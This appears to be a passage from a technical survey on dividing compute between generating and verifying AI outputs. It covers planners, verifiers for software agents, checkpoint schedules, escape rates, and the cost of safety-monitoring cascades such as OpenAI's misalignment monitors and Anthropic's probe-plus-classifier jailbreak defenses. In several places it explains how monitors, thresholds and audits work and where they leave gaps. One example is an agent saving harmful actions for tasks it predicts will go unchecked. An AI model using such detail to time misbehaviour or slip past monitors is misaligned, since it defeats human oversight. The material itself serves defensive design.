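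The planner then lists the plans that fit the budget. A plan names one or two generators, the number of attempts by each, and either a number of judge calls or a threshold for acceptance. SPLIT predicts each plan's success rate with Iyengar's success formula and picks the plan with the highest rate. Iyengar tested SPLIT on published outputs from 26 models and 175 software agents, using half of the tasks as the pilot and the other half to measure how far the chosen plan fell short of the best plan in hindsight. The table gives this loss in percentage points, averaged over budgets. The first two columns use a simulated verifier.

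| Plan | MATH | Programming contests | MATH-500, judges | GPQA, judges | Software issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 11.95 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.20 | – |
| Always the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| One judge call per answer | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 | – |
| Nine judge calls per answer | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 | – |
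| Fixed acceptance threshold | – | – | – | – | 2.62 |

The planner lost between 0.02 and 0.8 points, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. The exponent rule's large loss is weak evidence about Singhi and colleagues' own finding, because Iyengar paired their rule with the most accurate generator, which could not run within the smallest MATH budgets. On MATH-500, where the only choice was between solving and verifying, the rule did as well as the planner. The planner's result on software issues also depends on a good choice of verifier model. When SPLIT chose the verifier model itself, it lost 0.56 points.

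SPLIT can choose a good plan even when its forecasts are inaccurate, because it only needs to rank the plans correctly. Suppose two plans succeed 50% and 46% of the time, and SPLIT predicts 61% and 56%. Both forecasts are at least ten points too high, but SPLIT still picks the better plan. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but its choices lost only 0.54 points.

Operators need to be more careful when they use SPLIT to predict an actual success rate. Iyengar compared SPLIT with a simple power law fitted to the pilot's results, using both to make predictions well beyond the size of the pilot. With the simulated verifier, SPLIT's average error was 1.9 points, against 7.6 for the power law, which kept predicting growth after false acceptances had stopped it. With real tests on programs, SPLIT's advantage shrank to about half a point. The power law predicted coverage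 better, with an error of 2.6 points against 3.3. It was also better for software agents when the system picks the highest-scoring patch, with an error of 1.6 points against 3.3, again because a pilot contains few examples at the top of the score distribution. A version that used a smooth curve for those top scores turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7.

Forecasting from the judges' average error rates also failed. With 64 candidates per GPQA question, this method predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine judge calls, about twice the actual 4.8. Judges behave differently on easy and hard questions, and averaging hides this. When SPLIT used the verdicts on each pilot question separately, it predicted a gain of 4.6 points.

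The budgets also exclude the pilot. On MATH it covered 64 problems with 32 attempts at each, which required 2,048 labeled answers per generator. The plan's savings could easily make up for that work over a million tasks, but not over a hundred. Such a plan also treats every task alike, and varying the effort within a task may help more. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports 55.2% accuracy on MATH-500 with 44.8 selectively placed verifier calls, compared with 45.0% for 64 calls spread uniformly.

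### Software agents and proofs

Most compute-matched results come from mathematics and from models released in 2024 and 2025. Measurements on newer software agents mostly compare systems at an equal number of runs. Voting is seldom possible for these agents, so the main question has been how often a verifier can pick out a correct solution when at least one run has produced one.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 make five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line jobs. A single run succeeded on average 83.1% of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. Their verifier, built on the older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked a successful run on 86.5% of tasks, which is 38% of the possible gain over a single run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the verifier chose among three patches, each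 from a different model. The average model solved 76.1%, the best model 76.8%, the verifier's choices 78.2% and a perfect choice 84.4%. Running three agents and a verifier solved 1.4 percentage points more than running the best agent alone.

These gains took many verifier calls. The verifier reads two runs side by side and judges them on three criteria, eight times each. The first round of a tournament among five runs has five pairs, so it takes 120 calls, each with two complete runs to read. Kwok and colleagues also measured how much repetition and multiple criteria each helped, using pairs of one successful and one failed run. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised the share of pairs the verifier ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%. They attribute the small size of the gain to biases that recur on hard examples. Any one of the three criteria gave 75.2% to 76.4%, while all three together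 gave 78.3%, which is about as accurate as repeating one evaluation 16 times.

Kwok and colleagues achieved another improvement, with even less compute, by changing how they calculated the verifier's score. A judge that gives its single most likely score rated both runs equally in 27% of comparisons. Averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, removed these ties, and one such evaluation matched 16 ordinary ones. This method adds almost no compute, so an operator with access to these probabilities should try it before running repeated checks.

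The choice of verifier can matter more than the number of runs. In *SWE-World* (2026), an agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one run. With eight runs, a verifier that wrote out a predicted test report for each patch raised this to 68.2%. Two other verifiers reached only 59.4% and 59.6% on the same runs, and one of them stopped improving after about five. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used existing verifiers of this kind on 32 runs and gained 4.5% with its largest model, far less than perfect selection would have gained. A better verifier for 8 runs is therefore likely to be a better use of compute than going from 8 runs to 32 with a mediocre one.

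Another option is to use less compute for generation. *SWE-Replay* (2026) starts some new attempts from selected steps of earlier ones, without a reward model. This cut the cost of repeated attempts by up to 17.4% and slightly increased the number of issues solved.

Compute is divided differently with formal proofs, where checking a finished proof takes little compute but writing it can take a lot. *LARK* (2026) uses language-model agents and the proof checker Lean to establish that AI-written kernels, small programs for graphics processors, compute what they should. On its first level of tasks, writing two proofs took 95% to 99% of the tokens in a run. Weaker models spent most of their tokens on the first proof and rarely reached the second. A verifier with almost no false acceptances can therefore use more compute than any other part of a system, and most of that compute goes to generating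 proofs, which involves failed attempts and a cap on retries.

### The missing count of escapes

Voting and best-of-N always return an answer, so every wrong answer in these experiments is also an escape. By that measure, Weaver cut the escape rate from 27.8% with majority voting to 12.3%, and Kwok and colleagues' verifier cut it from 16.9% to 13.5% on command-line tasks. An operator with a tight limit on escapes would also want to know how far the rate falls if the system can withhold its least certain answers, which these experiments did not test.

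SPLIT allows abstention but counts it as a failure, like a wrong answer, which amounts to setting L, the harm from an escape, to zero. It therefore recommends no verifier for a single run per software issue, where filtering lowers the share solved by 7.4 percentage points. Without a filter, 67.5% of issues receive a wrong patch. If the verifier caught half of those, it would block 33.75 wrong patches per 100 issues and lose 7.4 correct ones, which is worthwhile whenever L exceeds 0.22. In that case, an operator who thinks a wrong patch does at least a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good should reject SPLIT's recommendation.

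A threshold alone would not be enough to add abstention to the other systems. Montgomery and colleagues trained their verifier to rank solutions to the same problem, so, like many reward models, it has no fixed standard for acceptance. Weaver outputs a probability that an answer is right, but calculates it as if the verifiers were independent. Suppose ten verifiers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, all accept an answer. Assuming independence multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 357, but if the ten always agree with one another, the correct factor is 1.8. The resulting probability would be far too high to use in deciding which answers are safe to deliver.

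The benchmarks are also too small to confirm a low escape rate. A system that let through no wrong answers on Singhi and colleagues' 128 problems could still have a true escape rate of 2.3%, and one that let through none on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified could have a rate of 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below one in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 labeled tasks with no escapes.

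## Choosing where and when to check

The plans so far check only finished outputs and treat every task alike. An operator can also check an agent's work partway through a long task, or check some tasks more heavily than others.

Long tasks need checks along the way because a single failed step can spoil the result. If each step fails independently with probability ε, all n steps succeed with probability (1 − ε)^n. At a per-step error rate of 1%, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 500-step task 0.7%.

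### How often to check

Suppose an agent works through n steps, a perfect check follows every k steps, and the agent redoes the whole segment if the check finds an error. A segment is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^k, so it takes (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. Each attempt costs k steps plus one check, and there are n/k segments. If a check costs c_v times as much as a step, the expected cost is

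T(k) = (n/k)(k + c_v)(1 − ε)^(−k).

Zhao and colleagues derive this law in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. With 100 steps, a 1% error rate and a check that costs as much as one step, it gives:

| Steps between checks | Expected cost in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 202 |
| 5 | 126 |
| 10 | 122 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 50 | 169 |
| 100 | 276 |

Frequent checks waste compute on checking, and infrequent ones waste it on redoing good work. Setting the derivative of ln T(k) to zero gives the best interval,

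k* = ½[√(c_v² + 4c_v/β) − c_v], where β = −ln(1 − ε).

Here the best interval, k*, is 9.5 steps. When errors are rare and checks use little compute, k* is close to √(c_v/ε), so a check that uses four times as much compute should run about half as often. The operator doesn't need precise estimates, because any interval from 5 to 20 steps keeps total compute within 6% of the minimum.

The formula assumes that a check takes the same amount of compute however long the segment is. That fits a test suite, but a reviewer that reads every step uses more compute on a longer segment. If the compute for a check is proportional to the segment length k, longer segments save no checking compute and only add rework, so it is best to check after every step. The formula also assumes that the agent can undo its work. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a database can't return to the last checkpoint,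 so such actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

Zhao and colleagues tested the law on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, which implies that 45% of unchecked chains should succeed, and 51 of 100 did. They then counted a perfect check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The best tested interval between checks was 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the law had predicted. In a further test on 100 new chains, checking every four steps left one failure and used 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as forecast. However, an ordinary program first combined each segment's operations into a single formula for the check to use, and the experiment did not count this computation. The result supports the scheduling rule but doesn't show that good checks are easy to build.

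When an agent's steps differ in risk, evenly spaced checks are no longer best. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents an algorithm for choosing where in an agent's plan a person should confirm its work. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, which the person always checks. For each possible starting point, it finds the next checkpoint that minimizes the person's total time, including the time to locate an error, correct it and let the agent redo the steps after it. In one five-state example, the checkpoints fall at the second, third and fifth states.

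### Imperfect checks on long tasks

If the check on each step sometimes accepts a wrong result, the errors it misses accumulate too. Zhao and colleagues show that when each accepted step is wrong with probability q, a chain of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Suppose every step is as hard as a task in the running example. With one check per step, 5% of the small generator's accepted steps are wrong, so a chain of 100 steps almost always fails. Three independent checks per step lower the chain's failure rate to 21%, and five lower it to 1%.

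The number of checks per step needs to grow only with the logarithm of n/δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. Extra checks also reject some correct steps, so with the example's check, a chain ten times as long needs about 10.8 times as many generator calls.

Cheap checks on each step can be combined with occasional thorough reviews. Zhao and colleagues give the cost of this combination as

T(t,k) = (n/k)(k·g_t + c_s)(1 − q_t)^(−k),

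where g_t is the cost of getting one step past t cheap checks, q_t is the chance that such a step is still wrong, and c_s is the cost of a perfect review. If a review costs 10 units, the running example's small generator gives these results:

| Cheap checks on each step | Best number of steps between reviews | Units per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 33 | 4.3 |

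Two low-compute checks are best if their errors are independent. If 15% of wrong steps always fool the check, as in the earlier example of shared errors, adding a second low-compute check raises the compute used to 5.4 units, and a single check is best.

### Voting on every step

When a task has no verifier, a system can still compare several answers to each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

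Each model call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. It returned one move and the position that followed. The system kept sampling until one answer had k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k].

Each extra vote in the lead therefore multiplies the odds that the leading answer is correct by p/(1 − p), just as a check's acceptance multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a 1% error rate, a 95% chance of finishing without an error requires a lead of three votes for 1,000 steps and four for a million. A task of s steps takes about s·k/(2p − 1) calls in total, so the number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s.

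GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length, completed the puzzle without error using a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues chose it because it had the lowest expected cost under the formula of the proprietary models they compared. Nearly all the calls came in the first three rounds of voting, although one step took 18 rounds.

Zhao and colleagues prove that on some tasks, no method that only samples answers at each step can avoid the logarithmic factor, whereas a perfect check removes it. At a 1% error rate, voting through a million steps takes about 4.1 calls per step. Using a perfect check that takes one call and runs every ten steps reduces the total to 1.2 calls per step.

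Voting also depends on splitting the task finely. If one call covers m steps, two answers count as the same vote only when they match at every step, and the compute needed rises by a factor of about p^−(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a step right. With a 1% error rate, that factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every step has one right answer, the prompt supplied the strategy, and the error rate stayed nearly constant as the number of disks grew. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important real problems can be split this way, though they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

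Shared errors are a danger here too, since one step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer is enough to ruin the solution. Meyerson and colleagues found more steps where the first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce. They reduced the number of such steps by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which often came from confused reasoning. Repairing the format instead of discarding these answers left more shared errors.

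Newer models need less splitting of tasks into separate calls. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 linked competition problems. It solved every problem in 64 chains when given a whole chain per call, and in all 70 when each problem had its own call followed by a verifier. The second method used about 2.5 times as many input tokens.

### Checking partway through a solution

A system must also choose how often to check its work within a single mathematical solution. In beam search, a verifier scores several partial solutions after every step, and the system continues only the best. Best-of-N scores only complete solutions. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests intervals between these extremes. Its system calls the verifier every g steps. Between calls, it keeps the best partial solutions,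 extends each by g − 1 steps, and then writes several versions of the next step.

Longer intervals reduce generation as well as checking, because the system branches less often. With four branches, it writes four steps for every step of progress when g = 1 but only two when g = 3. In these experiments, most of the savings came from generating less.

The results partly match what the checkpoint law would predict. A strong generator did best with sparse checks. On MATH-500, checking every third step reached about 88%, using a quarter of the compute needed to reach 87.5% by checking every step. A weaker generator did best with a check after every step, and harder problems generally needed more frequent checks. But on AIME, the hardest problems tested, sparse checks often did better at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration may help more there, or that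 the verifier may judge individual steps less reliably. The law assumes a perfect check, which would not have that reliability problem.

They then chose the interval separately for each difficulty level, using 250 other problems. At 64 generations per problem, this reached 90.1% accuracy with about half the compute of beam search, which reached 87.0%. A more diverse form of beam search reached 89.2%, so the method's main advantage over the best alternative was that it used less compute. The method relied on the benchmark's difficulty labels, but an operator would usually have to estimate difficulty.

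The amount of checking can also vary from step to step within a problem. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* first discards steps that break explicit rules, for example by using an undefined symbol, without calling the verifier. It then ranks the remaining candidates and sets the number of verifier calls, within a fixed minimum and maximum, based on how much the candidates' scores vary.

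### Which parts of a workflow to check

Many agent systems split a task into a graph of subtasks, where later subtasks use the results of earlier ones. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) investigated which subtasks most need checking by introducing faults in more than 100 workflows. They altered a subtask's instructions, removed its context or replaced its output, then reran everything that depended on it and measured the change in final accuracy.

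Faults in the final subtask did the most damage, because no later subtask could correct them. Faults in the first subtask did the second most, since a misread instruction affects everything after it. Among the rest, subtasks that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable, while the number of subtasks that used a result made little difference. Sherlock therefore checks the final subtask first, then the first subtask, then the others in order of how many inputs they have, until the budget runs out.

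This ordering measures the damage from a fault but not how often each subtask fails. A better measure of a check's value is

(chance of an error × damage if it remains × share of errors the check catches) / cost of the check.

Suppose the final subtask fails 1% of the time and always ruins the result, while a middle subtask fails 10% of the time but later subtasks repair half of its errors. If the checks are equally good and take the same compute, the middle subtask should be checked first, because its errors ruin five times as many results. Final accuracy misses some damage, though, since the final answer may still be right even if a middle subtask deletes the wrong files.

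Sherlock also learns which kind of verifier to use. The candidates range from asking the same model to revise its answer to a debate between models. A single check used up to 53 times as much compute as the subtask, and checks that used more compute were not always more accurate. A small trained model reads the subtask's prompt and picks the verifier with the highest predicted accuracy gain minus λ times compute, where λ is the weight that the operator gives to compute.

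To save time, Sherlock starts the next subtasks while the verifier is still running and discards their results if the verifier changes the answer. If the verifier leaves an answer unchanged 80% of the time and the next subtasks use 10 units of compute, the expected waste is 2 units. On average across three benchmarks, Sherlock was 18.3% more accurate than a system with no verification. Starting subtasks early cut the time to a verified result by up to 48.7%. An operator should turn off early starts before any irreversible action, because the agent may take that action before the verifier has finished.

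### Giving tasks different amounts of compute

Fixed splits between solutions and checks overspend on easy tasks and underspend on tasks where more compute would help. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the alternative as an optimization problem. Let Acc(x,b) be the accuracy on task x with budget b, and C(b) the cost of that budget. The operator chooses a budget for each task so as to

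maximize the average of Acc(x,b) subject to an average cost of at most B.

As with the two versions of a safety budget, a price can replace the limit. If each unit of compute has price λ, the problem splits into a separate choice for each task:

b*(x) = the budget that maximizes Acc(x,b) − λC(b).

Raising λ never increases total compute use, so the operator can search for the value of λ that just uses up the budget. When returns diminish, every task receives compute until the next unit would gain less than λ. This is the marginal rule from reliability engineering, applied to tasks instead of stages.

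For example, suppose an equal mix of three kinds of task has these accuracies under majority voting:

| Task | 1 sample | 4 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Middling | 55% | 76% | 82% |
| Nearly hopeless | 4% | 5% | 5% |

Giving every task four samples yields 60% accuracy on average. If extra samples must add an average of at least 2 percentage points each, only middling tasks get four samples, and the others get one. Average accuracy is then 59%, with half the compute. If the threshold is 1 point, middling tasks get eight samples, and average accuracy rises to 61%, still with less compute than giving every task four.

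Zhai and colleagues' claim that this method solves the constrained problem exactly is true only when the chosen budgets use up the allowed total. Otherwise, the method can miss a slightly better plan, as the marginal rule did with a budget of 9, though the loss is negligible over many tasks.

An operator doesn't know Acc(x,b) for a new task. Zhai and colleagues measured it on 200 MATH problems of medium difficulty by sampling 48 answers to each, then trained a classifier to predict the best budget from features that take little compute to extract, such as question length. They prove that the loss in penalized value, Acc − λC, is at most the share of tasks given the wrong budget times the largest loss on any one task.

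With an average budget of three samples, the method raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy to 57.5%. The uniform plan scored 51.7%, but it used only two samples because the menu had no option for three. A fairer comparison is with budgets assigned at random with an average of three, which scored 53.4%. In a separate test over ten random splits of pooled data, the classifier picked the best budget 82% of the time and lost 1.9 percentage points of accuracy compared with perfect choices.

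### Using a cheap score to ration a costly verifier

A system that can adapt while it works doesn't need to predict a task's difficulty in advance. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) considers a system with a reward model that uses little compute and a verifier that uses a lot, such as a large test suite. Generating and scoring a candidate takes c_rew compute, and verifying one takes c_ver. The system stops when the verifier accepts a candidate.

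Suppose first that the system knows h(r), the chance that a candidate with score r is right, and how often each score occurs. The best policy is then to verify a candidate only if h(r) exceeds a threshold τ, which solves

c_ver × E[max(h(R) − τ, 0)] = τ × c_rew.

The expected total compute is c_ver/τ. A successful verification saves the compute needed to restart the search, so verifying is worthwhile when h(r) × c_ver/τ exceeds c_ver, or equivalently when h(r) > τ.

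Suppose 10% of candidates score high and are right half the time, and the rest are right 2% of the time. If generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and verifying one takes 10, the threshold for verification is a 25% chance of being right. The system should therefore verify only high-scoring candidates, and it will use 40 units on average to find a correct one. It would use about 162 if it verified every candidate.

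In practice, h and the distribution of scores are unknown. Dughmi and colleagues propose an algorithm, ADAP, that requires only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It works in rounds, with the compute roughly doubling each time. In each round, it generates new candidates, adds them to a pool of unverified ones and verifies the highest-scoring candidates in the pool. Its expected compute is at most 154 times that of the best policy designed with both h and the score distribution known. That bound is too loose for planning a budget, but it holds for every task that the generator can solve.

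Some assumption about the scores is necessary. If right answers could have any score, a system with no prior knowledge might have to verify nearly everything, while one with full knowledge would verify only the right kind of candidate. Dughmi and colleagues prove that the gap between the two systems can then be at least a quarter of c_ver/c_rew.

ADAP did much better in experiments than its bound suggests. It solved all 83 programming problems using about four times the least compute possible in hindsight. A fixed plan needed at least 5.5 times as much compute as ADAP to solve them all, and the best fixed plan using the same compute as ADAP succeeded in 88% of trials. On 27 competition mathematics problems, the best fixed plan using the same compute as ADAP succeeded in 74%.

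These experiments left out problems the generator never solved, including 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. ADAP would never stop on those, so it needs a retry cap. It also assumes a perfect verifier. With an imperfect one, it has the same problem as ordinary resampling on tasks the generator cannot solve. The low-compute score itself cannot cause an escape, because ADAP delivers only answers the verifier has accepted.

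### Learning which verifier to call

A system saves more by letting weak verifiers accept answers on their own, but then their errors become escapes. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, describe a system that learns which of several weak verifiers to use and when to consult a trusted but expensive one, called the oracle. It handles each answer in four steps:

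1. It picks a weak verifier at random, with better odds for those that have performed well.
2. It combines the verifier's score with the share of other sampled answers that agree with this one.
3. It accepts the answer if the combined score is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score is at or below a lower one, and asks the oracle if the score is in between.
4. It also sends a small random share of clear acceptances and rejections to the oracle, to find out how often the weak verifier is wrong.

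After each oracle verdict, the system adjusts the thresholds of the verifier it used to bring the rates of false acceptance and false rejection closer to their targets. It gives more weight to verdicts from rarely sampled regions so that random sampling doesn't bias the estimates. It also updates the odds of choosing each verifier, using a loss that combines prediction error and compute use.

Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, with high probability, both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, even if the questions change over time. They also prove that the expected loss from choosing verifiers exceeds that of the best single verifier by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of answers, so the average excess per answer shrinks toward zero.

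They tested the system with a 20% target for each error rate and two small Qwen models as weak verifiers, counted as using 0.1 and 0.2 of the compute of an oracle call. On MATH problems, the system accepted 16.5% of wrong answers and used the compute of 0.31 oracle calls per answer. An earlier method that used only one of the verifiers accepted 77% or 58% of wrong answers, depending on the verifier, and used slightly more compute. The system used the 0.1 verifier for 55% of answers to easy problems and 19% of answers to hard ones. This choice between verifiers may not be the main reason for the improvement, because the weak verifiers gave high scores even to wrong answers and the agreement signal helped separate those from right ones. Oracle calls used nearly two thirds of the compute, so the weak verifiers helped mainly by reducing the need for those calls.

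### Rare severe cases

All these adaptive methods optimize or control an average, so they can skip checks in the cases where an error would do the most harm. Zhai and colleagues' rule gives the fewest samples to easy tasks and to tasks that seem hopeless. That makes sense for accuracy, but the system still answers the hopeless tasks, usually wrongly. If some of those answers could cause serious harm, it should check them carefully or abstain.

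A guarantee on the average error rate does not rule this out. Suppose 10 of 1,000 wrong answers are dangerous. A system that accepts all 10, along with 19% of the others, has a false acceptance rate of 19.8%, which is within Hajihashemi and Shen's 20% target.

One remedy is to weight errors by severity. Instead of accuracy, the operator can choose each task's budget to minimize

L(x) × (chance of an escape) + λC(b),

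where L(x) is the harm from an escape on task x. Suppose an ordinary output is wrong 5% of the time with L = 1, and a sensitive one is wrong 0.1% of the time with L = 10,000. If a check catches 80% of errors, it prevents 0.04 units of harm on the ordinary output and 8 on the sensitive one. Counting errors equally would put the ordinary output first, even though checking the sensitive one prevents 200 times as much harm.

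Severity weights fail if the system does not identify which tasks are dangerous. Setting a minimum amount of checking for every task gives some protection against this. Suppose a million tasks produce 100 dangerous outputs, and a classifier marks the tasks behind 80 of them as sensitive. If the system runs four of the running example's checks on each sensitive task and none on the rest, about 20 dangerous outputs go undetected. Running one check on every other task lowers this to about 4 and uses up to 500,000 more units of compute. The optimization still works with a minimum, because the operator only has to remove smaller budgets from each task's options. A minimum also prevents an agent from saving harmful actions for tasks that it can predict will go unchecked.

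Random audits are a weaker form of protection. If the system audits 2% of accepted outputs, a repeated failure has to occur about 35 times before the chance of catching it reaches 50%. In Hajihashemi and Shen's system, an audit also leaves the original decision unchanged, so a wrong answer goes out even when the oracle has identified it. Such audits can improve later decisions, but to stop the first severe failure, the system must finish checking before it delivers the output or acts.

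## What safety monitoring costs in deployed systems

Checking every output before delivery is practical only if the first check uses very little compute. Developers' figures imply that monitoring adds about 1% to 24% to the compute used to generate the outputs it covers. The amount depends heavily on how many cases the first check passes on to a second check that uses more compute.

### What OpenAI covers and who pays

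In August 2026, OpenAI published a monitoring overhead of roughly 20% of the compute its monitors cover, not of all the compute the company uses. The overhead varies substantially between workloads. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs. On August 7, the company determined that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

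An OpenAI spokesperson described the cost of monitoring as internal research spending that the company will not pass on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, the 20% overhead would add 2% to the company's total compute, and if it monitored half, 10%.

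OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works. In the August description, such classifiers run on every token the model writes and are meant to flag anything that might need a closer look. The next three layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, which use progressively more compute on the cases that reach them. They go through everything the agent did from start to finish, along with its reasoning if they can see it, and look for signs that it entered systems without permission, stole data, caused damage or tried to get around its safeguards.

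OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A false alarm can therefore halt a legitimate training run as well as take up staff time.

### Why cascades use little compute

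Let a probe cost c₁ and send a share e of all traffic to a reviewer that costs c₂, with both costs measured as shares of the compute used for generation. The overhead of the cascade is

c₁ + e × c₂.

If the probe catches a share d₁ of bad outputs, and the reviewer catches a share d₂ of the bad outputs it receives, the cascade catches a share d₁ × d₂ of all bad outputs.

Take a probe that costs 0.1% of generation, catches 95% of bad outputs and sends 5% of traffic to a reviewer. The reviewer costs 40% of generation and catches 90% of bad outputs. The overhead is 0.1% + 5% × 40%, or 2.1%. If the two make independent errors, they detect 95% × 90%, or 85.5%, of bad outputs. Without the probe, the operator would have to run the reviewer on everything or choose outputs at random:

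| Plan | Overhead | Bad outputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer on all traffic | 40% | 90% |
| Reviewer on a random half | 20% | 45% |
| Reviewer on a random 5.25% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Probe, then reviewer | 2.1% | 85.5% |

The cascade detects 18 times as many bad outputs as random review does with the same compute, because they are 19 times as common in the escalated traffic as in traffic overall. Reviewing everything would detect another 4.5% of bad outputs but would use 19 times as much compute.

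Shared misses do little harm in this arrangement because an alarm requires both layers to flag the output, and a miss by either one is enough to prevent it. The cascade would detect 90% of bad outputs if the reviewer also missed everything the probe missed, and 85% if the two never missed the same output. If either layer could raise an alarm alone, detection would instead be lower when their misses overlapped.

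Shared false alarms matter much more. Suppose the reviewer would flag 2% of harmless outputs if it saw them all. If its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, the cascade flags 5% × 2%, or 0.1%, of harmless outputs. But if the probe escalates every harmless output that the reviewer would flag, the cascade flags the full 2%, which is 20 times as many.

When the probe uses almost no compute, the overhead is roughly the share of traffic escalated times the compute needed to review it. This may help explain why monitoring an agent takes so much more compute than monitoring a chatbot. The reasoning monitor in *The Agent Knew* uses 4 to 8 times the agent's own compute, so reviewing even 5% of an agent's actions would add 20% to 40%, at least as much as OpenAI's whole estimate.

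### From 24% to about 1%

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the compute of the model they guarded, even after Anthropic switched to a smaller classifier to save compute. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

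A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, compared four systems. The first was the team's own version of the 2025 design, which used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. The others used classifiers that read the answer together with the prompt. To test them, Anthropic paid people to look for attacks that worked on many questions. It counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

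| System | Compute, 2025 design = 100 | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

These figures are relative to the compute used by the 2025 design, not by generation. If that design still added 23.7% to generation compute, the system with a probe would add about 0.8%. The conversion is rough because the classifiers and the models they guard changed between the two papers.

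The cascade formula accounts for most of the last saving. In the two-classifier cascade, the small classifier runs on all traffic and uses a third as much compute as the larger one, which receives about 10% of traffic. Relative to running the larger classifier on everything, the total compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes nearly all of that 77%. With 5.5% of traffic going on to the larger classifier, the total falls to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. The two-classifier cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but a threefold reduction came from a newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline, so the cascade itself saved much less than the table suggests.

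A probe takes little compute because it reads internal activity that the guarded model has already computed. By Cunningham and colleagues' count, a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. At two operations per parameter, the guarded model itself takes 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001%, well below the 0.1% used in the worked example.

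The best probe also detected attacks nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic set the thresholds of its probe and its classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks then succeeded against the best probe. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The probe and the classifier agreed with each other less than two classifiers did, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. The final system therefore combines the two scores on escalated exchanges, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%, instead of letting the classifier overrule the probe.

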